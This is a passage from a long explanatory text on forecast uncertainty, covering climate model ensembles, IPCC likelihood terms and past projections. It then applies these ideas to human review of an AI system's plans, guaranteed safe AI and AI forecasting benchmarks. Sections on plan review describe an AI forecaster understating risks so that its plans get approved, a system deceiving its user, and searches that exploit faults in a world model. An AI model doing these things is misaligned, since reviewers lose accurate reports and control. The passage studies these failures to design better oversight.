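| Low wall on foundations that allow a higher one later | 11 | 18 |

If p is the chance of the larger rise, the average costs are 10 + 60p, 16 and 11 + 7p. The adaptable wall is cheapest when p is between about 2% and 71%. A council member who thinks the chance is 10% and another who thinks it is 60% can therefore vote for the same wall. The adaptable wall works only if the town notices the rise in time to build it higher.

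Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that this method needs judgement too, because analysts choose the models, the range of inputs and the options. The table, for example, doesn't include a rise of 2 m, and all three walls might fail if that happened. Lempert and colleagues think the conventional method is probably more useful where scientists can estimate the probabilities well, or where there are few ways to hedge.

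### Why models are not a random sample

The climate models available for projections are the ones that research centres happened to build and contribute, a set that Hawkins and Sutton call an "ensemble of opportunity". They are not a random sample of all the models consistent with the evidence, so a projection by 30 of 40 models that a region will get drier does not by itself justify reporting a 75% chance of drying.

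Some centres submit several versions of one model, and others borrow a whole atmosphere or ocean component from another centre's model. Reto Knutti and colleagues drew a family tree of climate models in 2013 and found that related models gave similar results. Counting every model equally therefore gives larger groups of related models more influence.

Even weak similarity has a large effect. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, the average of m models is only as accurate as the average of

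m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 24 models and a correlation of just 0.1, this is about 7. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that a set of 24 real models was worth between 7.5 and 9 independent ones.

The range of results can also be too narrow, because each centre tries to build the best model it can and none is assigned to build one at the edge of what is possible. Schneider points out that every model leaves out some physical, chemical and biological processes, so the full range of uncertainty is probably wider than the models' range. *Probabilistic regional and seasonal predictions of twenty-first century temperature and precipitation* finds that existing methods underestimate uncertainty because they explore model error too little.

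### The "hot model" problem

The range of climate sensitivity among the CMIP6 models extended too high. A model's equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming it eventually reaches after carbon dioxide doubles. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18% of the CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 5 °C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous round. Many of the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly.

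A review by Steven Sherwood and colleagues (2020) narrowed the estimated range of climate sensitivity by combining the warming since the nineteenth century, evidence from earlier climates and the physics of processes such as cloud formation. This works well if the lines of evidence are independent. Suppose each of the three is three times as probable at a sensitivity of 3 °C as at 5.5 °C. If they are independent, together they favour 3 °C by 27 to 1, but if all three rest on the same mistaken assumption, they favour it by much less.

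The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report followed this approach for climate sensitivity, giving a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5–4 °C and a very likely range of 2–5 °C. That leaves roughly a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C, whereas counting the share of models above that level would have given 18%.

To project temperatures, the IPCC then:

1. took three studies that had weighted the CMIP6 models by how well they matched the observed warming;
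2. averaged the ranges from the three studies;
3. ran an emulator, a much simpler climate model, set to its own estimates of climate sensitivity;
4. averaged the emulator's range with the range from step 2.

The IPCC's figure notes describe this last step as a simple average of the two ranges. Averaging them has no deep justification in probability theory, but it keeps either method from determining the result alone. The resulting estimate of warming in 2100 was 0.2–0.7 °C lower than the average of all the CMIP6 models, depending on the scenario.

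The IPCC published these adjusted projections only for global temperature and sea level. Someone who studies harvests in Kenya needs local rainfall and daily extremes, which come from the original models. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, warned that many researchers were still averaging all the models. Carbon Brief describes two remedies from the comment.

One way to screen climate models is to drop those whose transient climate response lies outside 1.4–2.2 °C. The transient climate response is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled, before the oceans have caught up. This screening removes 40% of the models, and the rest roughly reproduce the IPCC's global temperatures. But 1.4–2.2 °C is only the likely range. There is about a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it, and the remaining models can't show the worst risks. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and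 colleagues (2022), in *Climate impact assessments should not discount ‘hot’ models*, opposed setting aside the models that warm the most. Carbon Brief recommends using those models to study unlikely but severe outcomes.

The other remedy is to report what happens at a given level of global warming, such as 2 °C, whenever each model reaches it. Hot models can then be counted like any others, because they differ only in reaching that level sooner. Researchers have to estimate separately when the world might reach it. Hulme (2022), in *Climate alone won’t define future worlds*, objects that worlds 2 °C warmer could differ radically in their politics, wealth and technology. Anyone estimating heat deaths at 2 °C, for example, still has to make assumptions about who will have air conditioning.

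### What the IPCC means by "likely"

The IPCC attaches fixed meanings to its words for probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A second scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. The IPCC used both scales for climate sensitivity. It had high confidence in the lower end of the very likely range, 2 °C, but only medium confidence in the upper end, 5 °C.

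These probabilities are expert judgements. The IPCC's *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities* (2001) calls its confidence levels degrees of belief and contrasts them with statistics of how often something has happened. There is only one real climate sensitivity, so nobody can test the range for it the way ECMWF tests thousands of rain forecasts. IPCC authors also don't all use the scales the same way. Swart and Petersen think the panel's working groups have legitimate reasons to differ, since physics, local impacts and economic policy offer different kinds of evidence.

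Readers often take the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than intended. In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports expressed. People took "very likely" to mean much less than 90% and "very unlikely" to mean much more than 10%, even when they could look at the IPCC's definitions. A 2014 study found the same tendency in 24 countries. Answers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

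A writer can easily give the probability as a number, and should also say what lies outside a range. "Likely between 2.5 and 4 °C" allows up to a one in three chance that the true value is outside that range. Values above 4 °C are the most dangerous part of the forecast, and a reader who takes 4 °C as the worst case will miss them.

### How past projections turned out

Some projections are now old enough to check. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 global temperature projections from 1970 to 2001 with later observations, up to 2017 at the latest. They called a projection consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

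This test checks both a model's physics and its makers' guess about emissions. RealClimate (2019) points out that even a model with perfect physics would have been wrong if its makers had assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, as some did. The actual level was a little over 410.

Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing:

response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

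The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose the forcing rose by 1 watt per square metre and the world warmed by 0.5 °C, but a modeller had assumed a rise of 1.5 watts per square metre and projected 0.75 °C of warming. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the response to a doubling is 1.85 °C in both cases, so the physics was right. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

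They also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change in temperature.

| Projection | Skill for warming over time | Skill for warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, middle emissions | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, low emissions | 0.66 | 0.28 |
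| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all the projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The 1988 projections are famous because the NASA scientist James Hansen presented them to the US Congress. The middle projection, which his team thought most plausible, overestimated the warming by about 54%. Its forcing rose 27% faster than actual forcing, mainly because the team expected more methane and halocarbons, which include the gases that damage the ozone layer. Correcting for that difference (1.54 / 1.27) leaves an overestimate of roughly 20%, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison.

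Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection was accurate partly by luck, because two errors nearly cancelled. It left out the heat that the oceans absorb, which made the response too strong, and every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak.

Correcting for forcing raised the number of consistent projections but left the average skill unchanged. More projections pass partly because past forcing isn't known exactly, which widens the margins of the comparison. For Manabe's projection, the margin for skill runs from −0.11 to 0.94. The 17 cases also aren't independent, since they overlap in time and are all compared with the same record of warming. And "no change" is an easy forecast to beat now, although it was reasonable in 1970, when the world seemed to have been cooling for some decades. Even so, the projections came before the warming they described and showed no general tendency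 to exaggerate it, which is good evidence that models capture the global response.

Geoffrey Supran and colleagues applied the same method in 2023 to projections by scientists at the oil company Exxon between 1977 and 2003, and judged 63–83% of them accurate. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues checked the IPCC's mid-1990s sea-level projection, which was for a rise of about 8 cm over the next 30 years. The sea rose by about 9 cm, but the projection had underestimated how much melting ice sheets would contribute.

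Regional projections have done less well. Robert Vautard and colleagues reported in 2023 that the hottest days in western Europe had warmed much faster than models simulate, partly because winds from the south had become more frequent. In none of the 170 simulations they examined, from 32 models, did changes in the winds add as much heat as in reality. A weather centre would correct a mismatch like this within a season or two. But climate scientists have only one observed trend to compare with the models, so they can't be sure whether the models share an error or Europe has had an unusual run of weather.

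### When the equations are slightly wrong

Some philosophers and statisticians think such errors undermine detailed climate probabilities altogether. Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and David Stainforth criticised the British government's 2009 projections, which gave probabilities of future temperature and rainfall for squares 25 km wide. They argued that every climate model's equations are somewhat inaccurate, and that in a chaotic system even a small inaccuracy can make the probabilities badly wrong. The projections included an allowance for model error, based on comparing the model used with others, but such comparisons can't reveal errors that all the models share.

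Lorenz's rule for M shows how this can happen. Suppose nature follows the rule, doubling M if it is below ½ and otherwise doubling its distance from 1, but the forecaster's model multiplies by 1.98 instead of 2. The forecaster knows that M starts between 0.3095 and 0.3105, and runs a thousand members starting in that range. After five steps they all lie between 0.138 and 0.169, so the model gives a 100% chance that M is above 0.12. The real M is between 0.064 and 0.096, so the true chance is zero. A more precise starting value would narrow the model's range around the wrong answer. Frigg and colleagues did a similar experiment in 2014 and showed that someone who offered bets at a model's odds would tend to go bankrupt.

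Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that a few simple equations can't show how often this happens in climate models. They also pointed out that climate scientists estimate long-run statistics, not a particular path from a particular start. These statistics can stay roughly accurate even when an error makes the predicted path wrong. For example, over thousands of steps, the model with 1.98 puts M above ½ about 52% of the time, while the true share is 50%.

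But long-run statistics aren't always reliable. If the forecaster uses 2.02 instead, M eventually goes above 1, becomes negative at the next step and never returns. That failure is easy to notice, but it would be harder to detect the error in a climate model that wrongly kept an ocean current stable, because the model could match the past century well and fail only in a warmer world.

The objection is stronger for some projections than for others. For global temperature, conservation of energy limits how wrong a model can be, and the record of half a century of projections supports the models. Rainfall in one valley in the 2080s depends on winds and storms that models simulate less well, and there is no comparable record. Oreskes, Stainforth and Smith (2010) argue in *Adaptation to Global Warming* that institutions need information for planning on the scale at which they have authority, and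 that global models lack forecasting skill on that scale. A probability for a 25 km square looks as precise as a weather forecast but has been tested far less.

### Ranges and storylines

One alternative is to publish a range without probabilities. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide where the range ends. A range that includes every physically possible outcome is too wide to guide a decision. Leaving out the outcomes that experts think too unlikely makes it narrower, but relies on a judgement about probability that the reader can't see. A report that gives a range should therefore explain how its authors decided what to leave out.

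In 2018, Theodore Shepherd, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, and colleagues proposed storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of how the future could unfold, with no probability attached. To make one, scientists can take a real storm and simulate it again with a warmer ocean and atmosphere. People in a city that flooded can then learn how much deeper the water would have been, even if nobody can say how often such a storm will come.

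Storylines can also explain why models disagree. Giuseppe Zappa and Shepherd (2017) found that much of the disagreement about winter rainfall around the Mediterranean came from differences in how strongly the air high above the tropics warms and how the stratospheric winds circling the Arctic change. They described separate futures for different combinations of the two. Averaging all the models would have merged these futures into a moderate drying, much as an ensemble mean can turn two possible storm tracks into moderate rain everywhere.

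A Spanish water company can't learn from a storyline how likely the driest of these futures is. But it can calculate how likely that future must be for a new reservoir to be worth its cost, as the town can for its wall, and then ask whether anyone who knows the evidence would put the chance below that.

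## How a review of an AI's plan could report a distribution of consequences

In a plan review, people examine what an AI system proposes to do before it does it. Suppose an AI system proposes to close the medicine stores of 12 hospitals and supply the hospitals from one warehouse. The plan would change thousands of orders, and suppliers, pharmacists and patients would react. No reviewer can follow all of these effects, so the reviewer needs a summary, and whoever writes it has to decide which effects to include.

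### Who chooses the effects

One way is to leave the choice to software. In notes on an online forum, a contributor called Eli sketched a system that generates hundreds or even millions of plans for a goal such as curing cancer, simulates each one, and ranks them with a model of what people want. The user then explores the highest-ranked plans in the simulation, while the system points out the consequences most likely to upset them. Eli warned that if the model lacks an important preference, a plan could contain something abhorrent that the system never points out, and that a system working against the user would have plenty of opportunities to deceive them.

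Software can pick out the effects people care about without already understanding human values. Some people object that it can't, and that if it did understand them, its plans would hardly need a review. But the software only needs to know that an effect matters to some people. A waiter who mentions that a dish contains peanuts knows that some customers are allergic, not whether this one is. Similarly, software can report that a plan halves the stock of insulin without knowing how a hospital weighs that against the savings.

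Small effects that add up are a harder problem. If the plan delays 10,000 prescriptions by two hours each, no single delay is large enough to include in a summary, but together they total 20,000 hours of waiting. So reviewers need thresholds for totals as well as for single events.

It is safer if people choose the thresholds, and do so before they see any results, because afterwards it is easy to pick ones that the plan happens to meet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for society to decide, by collective deliberation if possible, how much risk an AI system may pose. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the plan of a British research programme, treats this as an open research problem, because the people affected may disagree about risk and may be unable to say exactly what they would accept.

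### A procedure modelled on forecasting

The following procedure is an extrapolation from weather forecasting. It needs a world model, a model that predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts.

1. Before anyone runs the model, the reviewers write down the quantities and thresholds that matter and when they will measure each one.
2. Analysts run the model a few hundred times. They vary the facts that nobody knows exactly, the ways other people might respond, and the model's own assumptions.
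3. They pair each run with a second one that has the same unknown facts and the same chance events, but in which nobody carries out the plan.
4. They report the probability of passing each threshold with and without the plan, some typical outcomes, the worst runs in detail, and a list of what the model leaves out.
5. They store the forecast where nobody can change it, and score it once the outcomes are known.

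Published proposals for AI contain some of these steps. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a distribution of world models instead of one, as in step 2. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", which is the comparison in step 3. Ammann also wants software to check whether new observations still fit the model while a system operates. The weather-style scores in step 5 and the combination of all five steps are extrapolation.

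Pairing makes the plan's own effect much easier to see. In the hospital example, spending on medicines over 90 days might vary between runs with a standard deviation of £1 million, mostly because some winters bring more flu than others. The sampling error of the estimated saving is

σ × √(2(1 − r)/n)

where σ is that standard deviation, n the number of runs of each kind and r the correlation between the two runs of a pair. With 200 separate runs of each kind, r is zero and the error is £100,000. If the paired runs share the same flu season and their spending has a correlation of 0.9, the error falls to about £32,000. Without pairing, that precision would take 2,000 runs of each kind.

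This advantage can fade if the two runs of a pair diverge, as weather runs do. A shortage that appears in only one run of a pair may then be due to chance rather than the plan, so analysts have to compare results across all pairs.

### A worked example

In this made-up example, the reviewers of the hospital plan define harm as at least one hospital running out of an essential medicine for more than 24 hours within 90 days. The analysts run 200 pairs.

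| | Shortage without the plan | No shortage without the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage with the plan | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| No shortage with the plan | 1 | 193 | 194 |
| Total | 2 | 198 | 200 |

Harm occurs in 6 of the 200 runs with the plan, or 3%. Because 200 runs are only a sample, the 95% interval for the probability of harm is about 1.4% to 6.4%. The interval is valid only if the model is right. If the model omits something important, such as pharmacists who hoard medicines once they hear about the plan, the true probability could be far outside the interval.

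Without the plan, harm occurs in 1% of runs, so the plan seems to add two percentage points. The evidence for this increase is weak because only six pairs of runs differ. In five of them, harm occurs only with the plan, and in the other, only without it. If the plan had no effect on shortages, a split at least this unfavourable to it would happen 11% of the time. If 800 pairs gave the same proportions, the split would be 20 to 4, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

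If the plan saves £200,000 on average and does add two percentage points to the probability of a shortage, it pays for itself on average as long as a shortage costs less than £10 million. Reviewers who think a shortage could kill patients may refuse to make that calculation and instead set a maximum probability of a shortage in step 1.

The typical outcome in this example is a modest saving and no shortage. In the worst run, a supplier's factory closes during a flu outbreak, and four hospitals run out of antibiotics for nine days. Reviewers can use that run even if they doubt the 3% figure. They could ask for a two-week reserve of antibiotics at each hospital, then have the analysts rerun all 200 pairs with the reserve in place.

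Two hundred runs show almost nothing about very rare disasters. If the plan has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, there is a 2% chance that any of the runs contains it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses the related problem of estimating the chance that an AI system will ever suggest a catastrophic action, when even billions of samples may contain no such case. It proposes looking inside the network for the conditions that would together produce the action. If 20 conditions must hold at once and each holds 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But multiplying assumes that the conditions are independent, and if they always occur together, the probability is 1%. In the center's experiments, the approach had not yet beaten a standard sampling method that concentrates on the dangerous cases. It also needs a detector that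 recognises a catastrophe, which the center does not yet know how to build.

### Models of people

Weather forecasters have advantages that most plan reviewers lack. They know the equations that govern the atmosphere, forecast the same quantities every day, and learn within days whether they were right. The atmosphere doesn't react to their forecasts, and they have no stake in the outcome.

No equations predict how pharmacists or suppliers will respond to a new warehouse. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a model of physical consequences isn't enough, because AI actions have unforeseen effects on the human social world as much as on the physical one.

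Language models can write a world model for each new situation, but the model may not match the situation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on descriptions of nine simple games. Each language model had to write a formal model of each game three times, including its players, states, actions and probabilities. Of the 135 formal models, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were consistent, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' reference model. The main error was adding structure that the reference didn't contain. Some mismatches may be harmless, since two good models can describe a game at different levels of detail. But the games had known rules, and a hospital doesn't have rules that complete.

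Djaffal and colleagues also tested 14 situations that depend on local customs, such as a robot arranging the seats for a company dinner. Naming the country changed the structure of the world model for most of the language models. The wording of a plan's description could therefore change its forecast risk. Analysts could reduce this problem by giving several language models differently worded descriptions and treating the results as one ensemble. However, models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

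Another way to deal with human behaviour is to list the ways people might act, without giving them probabilities, and require the AI system to be safe under each one, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. If pharmacists might respond in three ways, with a 1%, 2% or 12% chance of a shortage, an ensemble that weights them equally gives an average of 5%, while the stricter method gives "at most 12%". Unlike the average, this limit doesn't depend on weights that nobody can check. But the method may lead reviewers to reject almost every useful plan, because some human response could make nearly any plan harmful.

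Developers can test the forecaster in a simulated world they have built, because they know its rules and can run the same plan in it a thousand times. They can then check whether harm follows in 3% of runs when the forecast probability is 3%. A good result shows that the forecaster works in worlds of that kind. But if the forecaster and the simulation rely on the same false assumption about people, the forecaster can pass every test and still be wrong about real hospitals.

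### Plans that happen only once

The hospitals will move their stores only once, and one outcome can't show whether a stated probability was accurate. Distinguishing a stated probability of 3% from a true probability of 6% takes the outcomes of about 260 independent plans, by the same calculation as for rare weather events. An organisation that carries out 50 plans a year would need more than five years, and its AI systems would change several times in that time.

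The record would also have gaps. If reviewers reject every plan with a risk above 5%, they never learn whether plans given a 20% risk cause harm that often. For approved plans, they see only one half of each pair, the winter with the new warehouse, and never the same winter without it.

One remedy is to replay past plans, much as ECMWF makes reforecasts. Analysts give the forecaster only the information available when an organisation made an old decision, then compare the forecast with what happened. This could provide hundreds of outcomes quickly. However, an AI forecaster's training data may include those outcomes. Also, people made most of the old plans, and an AI system may propose things nobody has tried.

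Another remedy is to carry out the plan in small, reversible steps. The hospitals could supply two of the 12 sites from the warehouse for a month, compare them with the other ten, and continue only if the results fit the forecast. If they choose the two sites at random, the other ten also show roughly what the missing runs without the plan would have shown. But some dangers appear only at full scale. A warehouse fire could leave all 12 hospitals without medicine only once they all depend on it, and suppliers may wait to raise their prices until the hospitals have no alternative. Some steps, such as dismissing experienced storekeepers, are also hard to undo.

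### A new list for every plan

ECMWF has forecast near-surface temperature for decades, so it has a long record of scores for those forecasts. A hospital plan and a plan to rewrite a bank's software have few effects in common, so their forecasts are hard to combine into one record. Reviewers could forecast the same few quantities for every plan, such as deaths, money lost, laws broken and irreversible changes, and add a few specific to each plan. The shared quantities would slowly build up a record, but there would be almost no record for the specific ones, which may matter most.

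Any fixed list can miss an effect that nobody thought of. To look for such effects, analysts could compare every quantity in the paired runs and show reviewers the largest differences. If the plan affects none of 1,000 quantities, about 50 will still differ significantly at the usual 5% level, so the analysts should repeat the comparison with new runs. Even then, they will find only effects on things that the model includes, so a model without staff morale can't show that the plan damages it.

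### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People, unlike storms, change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. Suppose pharmacists order extra stock whenever they read that a shortage is possible, which makes the chance of a shortage 2% plus half the chance that analysts publish. If the analysts publish 2%, the true chance becomes 3%. The only accurate forecast is 4%, because 2% plus half of 4% is 4%. Analysts can find this number only if they know how strongly the pharmacists will react.

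Sometimes no published forecast can be right, because people act on it. If hospitals build up reserves whenever the forecast chance of a shortage is above 10%, and the reserves cut that chance from 20% to 2%, then any forecast above 10% is too high and any forecast of 10% or less is too low. Over many such cases, a forecast of 20% would score badly even though it led hospitals to prevent most of the shortages.

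The analysts can instead publish two conditional forecasts, 20% if the hospitals don't build up reserves and 2% if they do. As with climate scenarios, nobody can score the forecast whose condition doesn't occur.

People also react to the AI system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a million miles of safe driving by an autonomous car may stop being a guide to its safety if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. Similarly, hospital staff who come to trust the warehouse might let their own emergency stocks run down, which would make a failure in its third year worse than one in its first month.

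### A forecaster with a stake

ECMWF has no stake in whether it rains, but an AI system that forecasts the consequences of its own plans could be biased. If developers train it to produce plans that people approve, the training may also favour forecasts that understate the risks, because those forecasts make the plans more likely to be approved.

Proper scoring rules give weak protection against this. They make honesty the best policy only for a forecaster with nothing else to gain. If reviewers approve any plan with a stated risk of 1% or less, a forecaster who believes the risk is 3% but reports 1% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.02², or 0.0004. The forecaster benefits from the false report if approval is worth more than that, in the same units. The logarithmic score raises the expected penalty to about 0.013, which is still small.

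A separate forecaster would have less reason to understate the risk, because its developers would reward it only for its score, never for approvals. But it can still repeat the planner's mistakes. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that a model's value as an evaluator depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates, and that shared data can make both fail in the same way. A forecaster much less capable than the planner might also fail to understand what the plan does.

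It would be convenient to use the planner's own knowledge of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals with many steps must have learned a model of its environment, and that others can extract this model by observing which actions it chooses for different goals. The proof assumes an environment that the agent can observe completely and whose rules never change. The error in each extracted probability is at most

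√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability, n the number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and 1 − δ its success rate as a share of the best possible agent's. For an agent that handles 101 sub-goals at least half as successfully as the best possible one, an event with a true chance of 0.1% can be off by 0.63 percentage points. The extracted model might therefore give it no chance at all. Richens and colleagues note that agents needn't learn such improbable events, but these are often the ones that a safety review most needs to include.

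### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Even an honest and unbiased forecaster can make reviewers too optimistic if the AI system compares many plans and proposes the one with the best forecast. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option chosen this way does worse on average than estimated. Every estimate contains some error, and the highest estimate is likely to be too high.

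For example, if 100 plans would each save £1 million and the forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of £200,000, the highest forecast will on average be about £1.5 million, which is about £500,000 too high. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the average distance between the highest and lowest of 100 such errors as 5.015 standard deviations. Because the errors are symmetrical, the highest is on average half that distance, or about 2.5 standard deviations, above zero.

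| Number of equally good plans | Average overrating of the best-looking one, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The overrating is smaller when some plans really are better than others. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and is 0.54 standard deviations too high on average. The original paper gave 0.22 for this average because of an error in the simulation. When the spacing is three standard deviations, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 98% of the time and is 0.07 standard deviations too high on average.

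A statistician's comment, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the choice of plan may be sound. If all 100 hospital plans are equally good, reviewers lose nothing by taking the best-looking one. But they would be wrong to budget for savings of £1.5 million or to accept a higher risk in return for them. The same effect makes the plan with the lowest forecast risk look safer than it is.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what was plausible before the analysis. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

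prior average + (V / (V + E)) × (estimate − prior average)

where V is the variance of the plans' true values and E the variance of the forecast errors. Say that plans of this kind save £1 million on average, with a standard deviation of £100,000, and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of £200,000. The fraction is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or one fifth. The highest of 100 forecasts will be about £1.56 million, and the correction reduces it to £1.11 million, which is what such a plan would save on average.

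The correction can also change which option to choose. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins but have unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60. Someone who chooses the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. Another reader objected that it is unclear what prior to use. Analysts might find 30 earlier cases for hospital warehouses, but for a plan unlike anything before it, they would have to guess both the average and the spread, and the correction would be only as good as those guesses.

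A fresh forecast by a separate forecaster removes the overrating of the chosen plan if its errors are independent of the planner's. If the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second forecast for the best of 100 plans is still too high by 0.6 × 2.5, or 1.5 standard deviations. Analysts can get part of the benefit with little extra work by running the chosen plan again with new random numbers, but this only removes luck in the sampling, because the new runs repeat every fault in the model.

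An AI system may search millions of plans instead of 100. If the errors were independent and normal, the best of a million would be overrated by slightly less than five standard deviations. A search that powerful is also likely to find plans that look good only because they exploit a fault in the world model, such as simulated suppliers who never run out of stock. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that optimisation can favour actions whose results a model predicts too optimistically. Smith and Winkler's correction doesn't help much in these cases, because the forecast error for such a plan can be much larger than the errors analysts measured on ordinary plans.

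### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want more than an estimate of the consequences. Their "guaranteed safe AI" is a family of approaches with three parts: a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification in that world model. The strongest result would be a proof that the system never violates the specification. Weaker versions give an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate with more computation.

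Even a perfect safety proof depends on the accuracy of the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

They also answer the objection that the world is too chaotic to model. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. Both points are sound, but neither makes the model accurate. They also argue that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, that would itself show that accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C by measuring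 and correcting the temperature, without predicting the weather. An AI system could likewise reach its goal by correcting its course, without anyone being able to predict the side effects.

Critics have focused on whether the world model matches reality. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that the approach only replaces one problem with another, since developers now have to show that the model is accurate. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the Perseverance rover as an example. Engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain faults, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

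According to the same critique, predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the whole human body over several years. In 2022 a leading project simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A reader replied that the actual proposals are narrower, for example a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. The reply is fair, because such a machine needs a list of forbidden sequences rather than a model of the body. But the machine wouldn't protect against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

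According to the critique, it would be much more reasonable to use formal models only for very rough estimates of failure rates. An ensemble report on a plan gives that kind of estimate. But the critique adds that engineers mostly get these rates from past results rather than from models of the future, and new kinds of plans have few past results.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme to develop the idea. An earlier version of *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a planned "gatekeeper", an AI system that would prove an upper limit on the probability that another system's actions have seriously unsafe consequences. Teams of people would audit the world models used in the proofs. The goal was to demonstrate this in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid.

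The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so training specialised ones for the task was less worthwhile. Ammann reports that £18 million went instead to tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, where a program's rules are known exactly. An earlier American project showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people on board.

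Dalrymple and colleagues expect that one system could combine strict models of its engineering with looser models of people. In the hospital example, engineers might prove that the warehouse's software always orders more of an essential medicine when its recorded stock falls below a set level. The analysts would still need an ensemble to estimate how often the supplier delivers late and how the pharmacists respond.

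## How well AI systems predict outcomes and the effects of actions

If an AI system forecasts late deliveries and hoarding by pharmacists, reviewers need to know how accurate its forecasts are. AI systems have a long record of predicting events in the news. The tests that more closely resemble a plan review are newer and smaller. They cover predictions of whole distributions of outcomes, the effects of interventions and the results of an agent's own actions.

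### AI systems against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of probability forecasts. It generates some questions automatically from published data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes the others from prediction markets and similar platforms, where people bet on or forecast elections, wars and other events. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

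By July 2026 the best AI systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news, makes forecasts with several models and uses another to weigh their reasoning. The institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. Its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected parity slightly later, in November 2026.

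The comparison is indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The newest AI systems have answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for the questions' difficulty, and this adjustment grows less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

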